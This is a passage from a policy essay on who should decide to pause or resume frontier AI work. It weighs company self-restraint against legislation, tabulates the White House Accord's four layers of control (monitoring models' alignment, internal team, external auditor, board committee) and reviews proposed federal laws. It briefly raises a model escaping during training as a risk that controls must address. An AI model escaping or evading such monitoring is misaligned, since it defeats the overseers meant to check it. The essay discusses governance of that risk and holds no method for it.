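Schmidt argues that participation and results can partly make up for each other. A sound procedure cannot make up for a lack of either, but a corrupt or secretive one can discredit both. A company that nobody elected would therefore have to justify its decisions mainly by their results. That is difficult when the decision is to resume dangerous work, because the results come afterwards and the worst of them would be irreversible.

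There is a case that companies' own limits can produce better results than regulation. Companies know their models better than any official does, and Amodei acknowledges an argument associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs well. Legislators can also act too late. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of a House task force on AI. The task force had published its report less than two years earlier.

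The case for having a legislature set the limits is that voters can replace legislators who get it wrong. Opponents can speak before a law takes effect, and courts can protect a minority that loses the vote. Legislators don't need to understand every model themselves, since they can require companies to share what they know and can appoint experts to assess it. People in other countries still have no vote for Congress, but it is accountable to Americans, and a company's board is not.

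### Whether a company needs permission to stop

A company that pauses on its own initiative is still making a decision for everyone. The philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) helps explain why someone might object even to a pause they welcome. Pettit argues that people are unfree when somebody else has unchecked power over them, even if that person never abuses it, as with a slave who has a kind master. On this view, a public that depends on a developer's good judgement is in a bad position whether the developer pauses or continues.

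The usual reply is that a company needs no mandate to decline to impose a risk, just as it doesn't have to ask the neighbours before deciding not to build a chemical plant. This is convincing when one company postpones one model, even if some patients might have benefited from it sooner. Requiring a public vote before a company could stop would also be perverse, since the danger would continue while people voted.

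However, the reply applies only when a company restricts itself. If the largest developers set a limit and get smaller ones to follow it, they are governing other companies. A developer that gives a powerful model to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, also decides which hospitals and banks get protection first. Switching off a service can harm the people who already rely on it in a way that withholding the next model does not.

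The reply also does not excuse a decision to resume. A company that starts again is imposing the risk it had previously declined to impose, and its earlier restraint gives it no extra authority to do so. This is a good argument for letting companies stop alone but involving a public body before they resume work that endangers everyone. Pettit's objection to unchecked power would still apply to the company's power over everything else, but it does not count against pausing.

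### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is part pledge and part government policy. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length.

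The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

| Layer | What the company must do | Date | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards must be |
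| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | 31 December 2026 | Whether executives can overrule the team |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 | When the auditor must finish |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the other layers and make sure the company fixes problems | Meeting by 31 January 2027 | Whether the public learns what the committee hears |

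A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who reports a year later. The commitment to a January board meeting is even weaker, because the companies promised only that they "will aim" to hold it, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. None of the layers includes a pause, so a company that finds a dangerous flaw has to fix it but may keep training in the meantime.

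Trump called the accord "morally binding". Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short, but *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) noted that this left questions about enforcement. Duball reported that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but did not mention the FTC, the consumer protection agency.

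A signatory without an auditor on 1 January would have broken its promise to the president, but the accord gives no agency the power to fine it. The FTC might try to treat the broken promise as deception. The president could criticise the company or direct government contracts to others. But neither companies nor the public can predict which breaches will anger a president, so such pressure is a poor substitute for a penalty set in advance.

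The task force that oversees the deadlines judges whether the pledge is working, but it also has the job of limiting the law that might replace it. Trump announced on 4 October that the director of national intelligence and the FTC's chairman would lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its job includes preventing overregulation, and it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*). It had adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

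The accord looks like the bargain Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett described, in which companies restrain themselves enough to make a law seem unnecessary. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as a success in itself, while Amodei called it only "a start", Basu reported. The text fits both views. It says that laws or regulations may eventually make sense, but the companies committed to the four layers regardless, according to Mascellino.

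The accord does better than a company's own pledge on participation, because an elected president signed it, but not much better on procedure. Executives and officials settled it at the White House without a vote in Congress, and Trump and Johnson were promoting it to reporters before anyone had published the text. It is also hardly more durable, since a signatory can ignore it and the next president need not continue it. Its results will be easier to judge once the auditors report, if they do so publicly.

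### Proposed federal laws

Amodei's November essay outlines a law with five elements, which Stanton describes in detail:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
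3. Embedded evaluators get roughly employee-like access to every frontier company.
4. A speed limit, such as a waiting period, prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. Further rules moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

These principles go well beyond what Amodei wanted in June, which was regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Under that plan, qualified outsiders would test large models for four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research), and the government could block or reverse a release. Aircraft regulation is a good guide for regulating products that become dangerous when customers use them. It is less helpful for a model that could escape during training, which is probably why the later proposal also covers work inside the company.

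Between the two essays, Anthropic circulated a confidential bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence. The government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, through wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

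The requirement to show an imminent catastrophe deserved the criticism. The company would hold most of the evidence, and by the time officials could prove that a catastrophe was imminent, a court order might come too late. But a government that can block any model could also use that power to punish companies it dislikes, and Anthropic has reason to fear this. In November, Amodei proposed a defined administrative process, which would prevent arbitrary or secret decisions without making officials wait for near-certainty. He now also asks for licensed evaluators.

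He also wants federal law to be mainly a floor that states can build on, Mowshowitz reports. Mowshowitz agrees for frontier models, but he would accept national rules that override state laws on ordinary matters such as content labels and deepfakes. The case for a single national standard is that companies cannot easily follow dozens of conflicting state laws. A federal floor is more durable, because state rules would remain if a later president stopped enforcing the federal ones. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a plan to block state AI laws for ten years.

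Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent systems and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A ban by Congress would have a far better claim to represent Americans than a halt agreed between companies. The libertarian magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover AI systems people already use. If so, it would restrict much more than the next dangerous step. Polls also suggest that many voters who support a ban would prefer strict standards.

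A new department could make the law more durable by employing staff to enforce it, but a hostile president could appoint a head who opposed the ban. In November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. That proposal is closer to Amodei's fourth principle, though a ban would go further than a waiting period, which might only delay recursive self-improvement.

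Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that they would try to regulate AI but the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house, so they would need many Republicans. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might cooperate, having "seen the consequences of their inaction". Even the threat of a law could strengthen the companies' pledges, but the threat is weaker if companies expect a veto.

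In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question how much the pace of frontier development should dominate this debate. They accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but expect human and organisational change to determine how fast its effects arrive. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They urge governments to reform institutions, and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

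Resilience has an advantage over pledges and speed limits because it does not depend on every developer holding back. A hospital that has repaired its software is safer whether the attack comes from a careless American company's model or one that a criminal has downloaded. But thousands of organisations would have to do the work, and many lack the money or staff, so resilience needs public spending and probably legislation as well. It would also offer less protection against a system already much more capable than the people defending against it. If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right about the pace of change, legislators have time to build those defences and correct early mistakes, but otherwise they may need the extra months that a slowdown provides.
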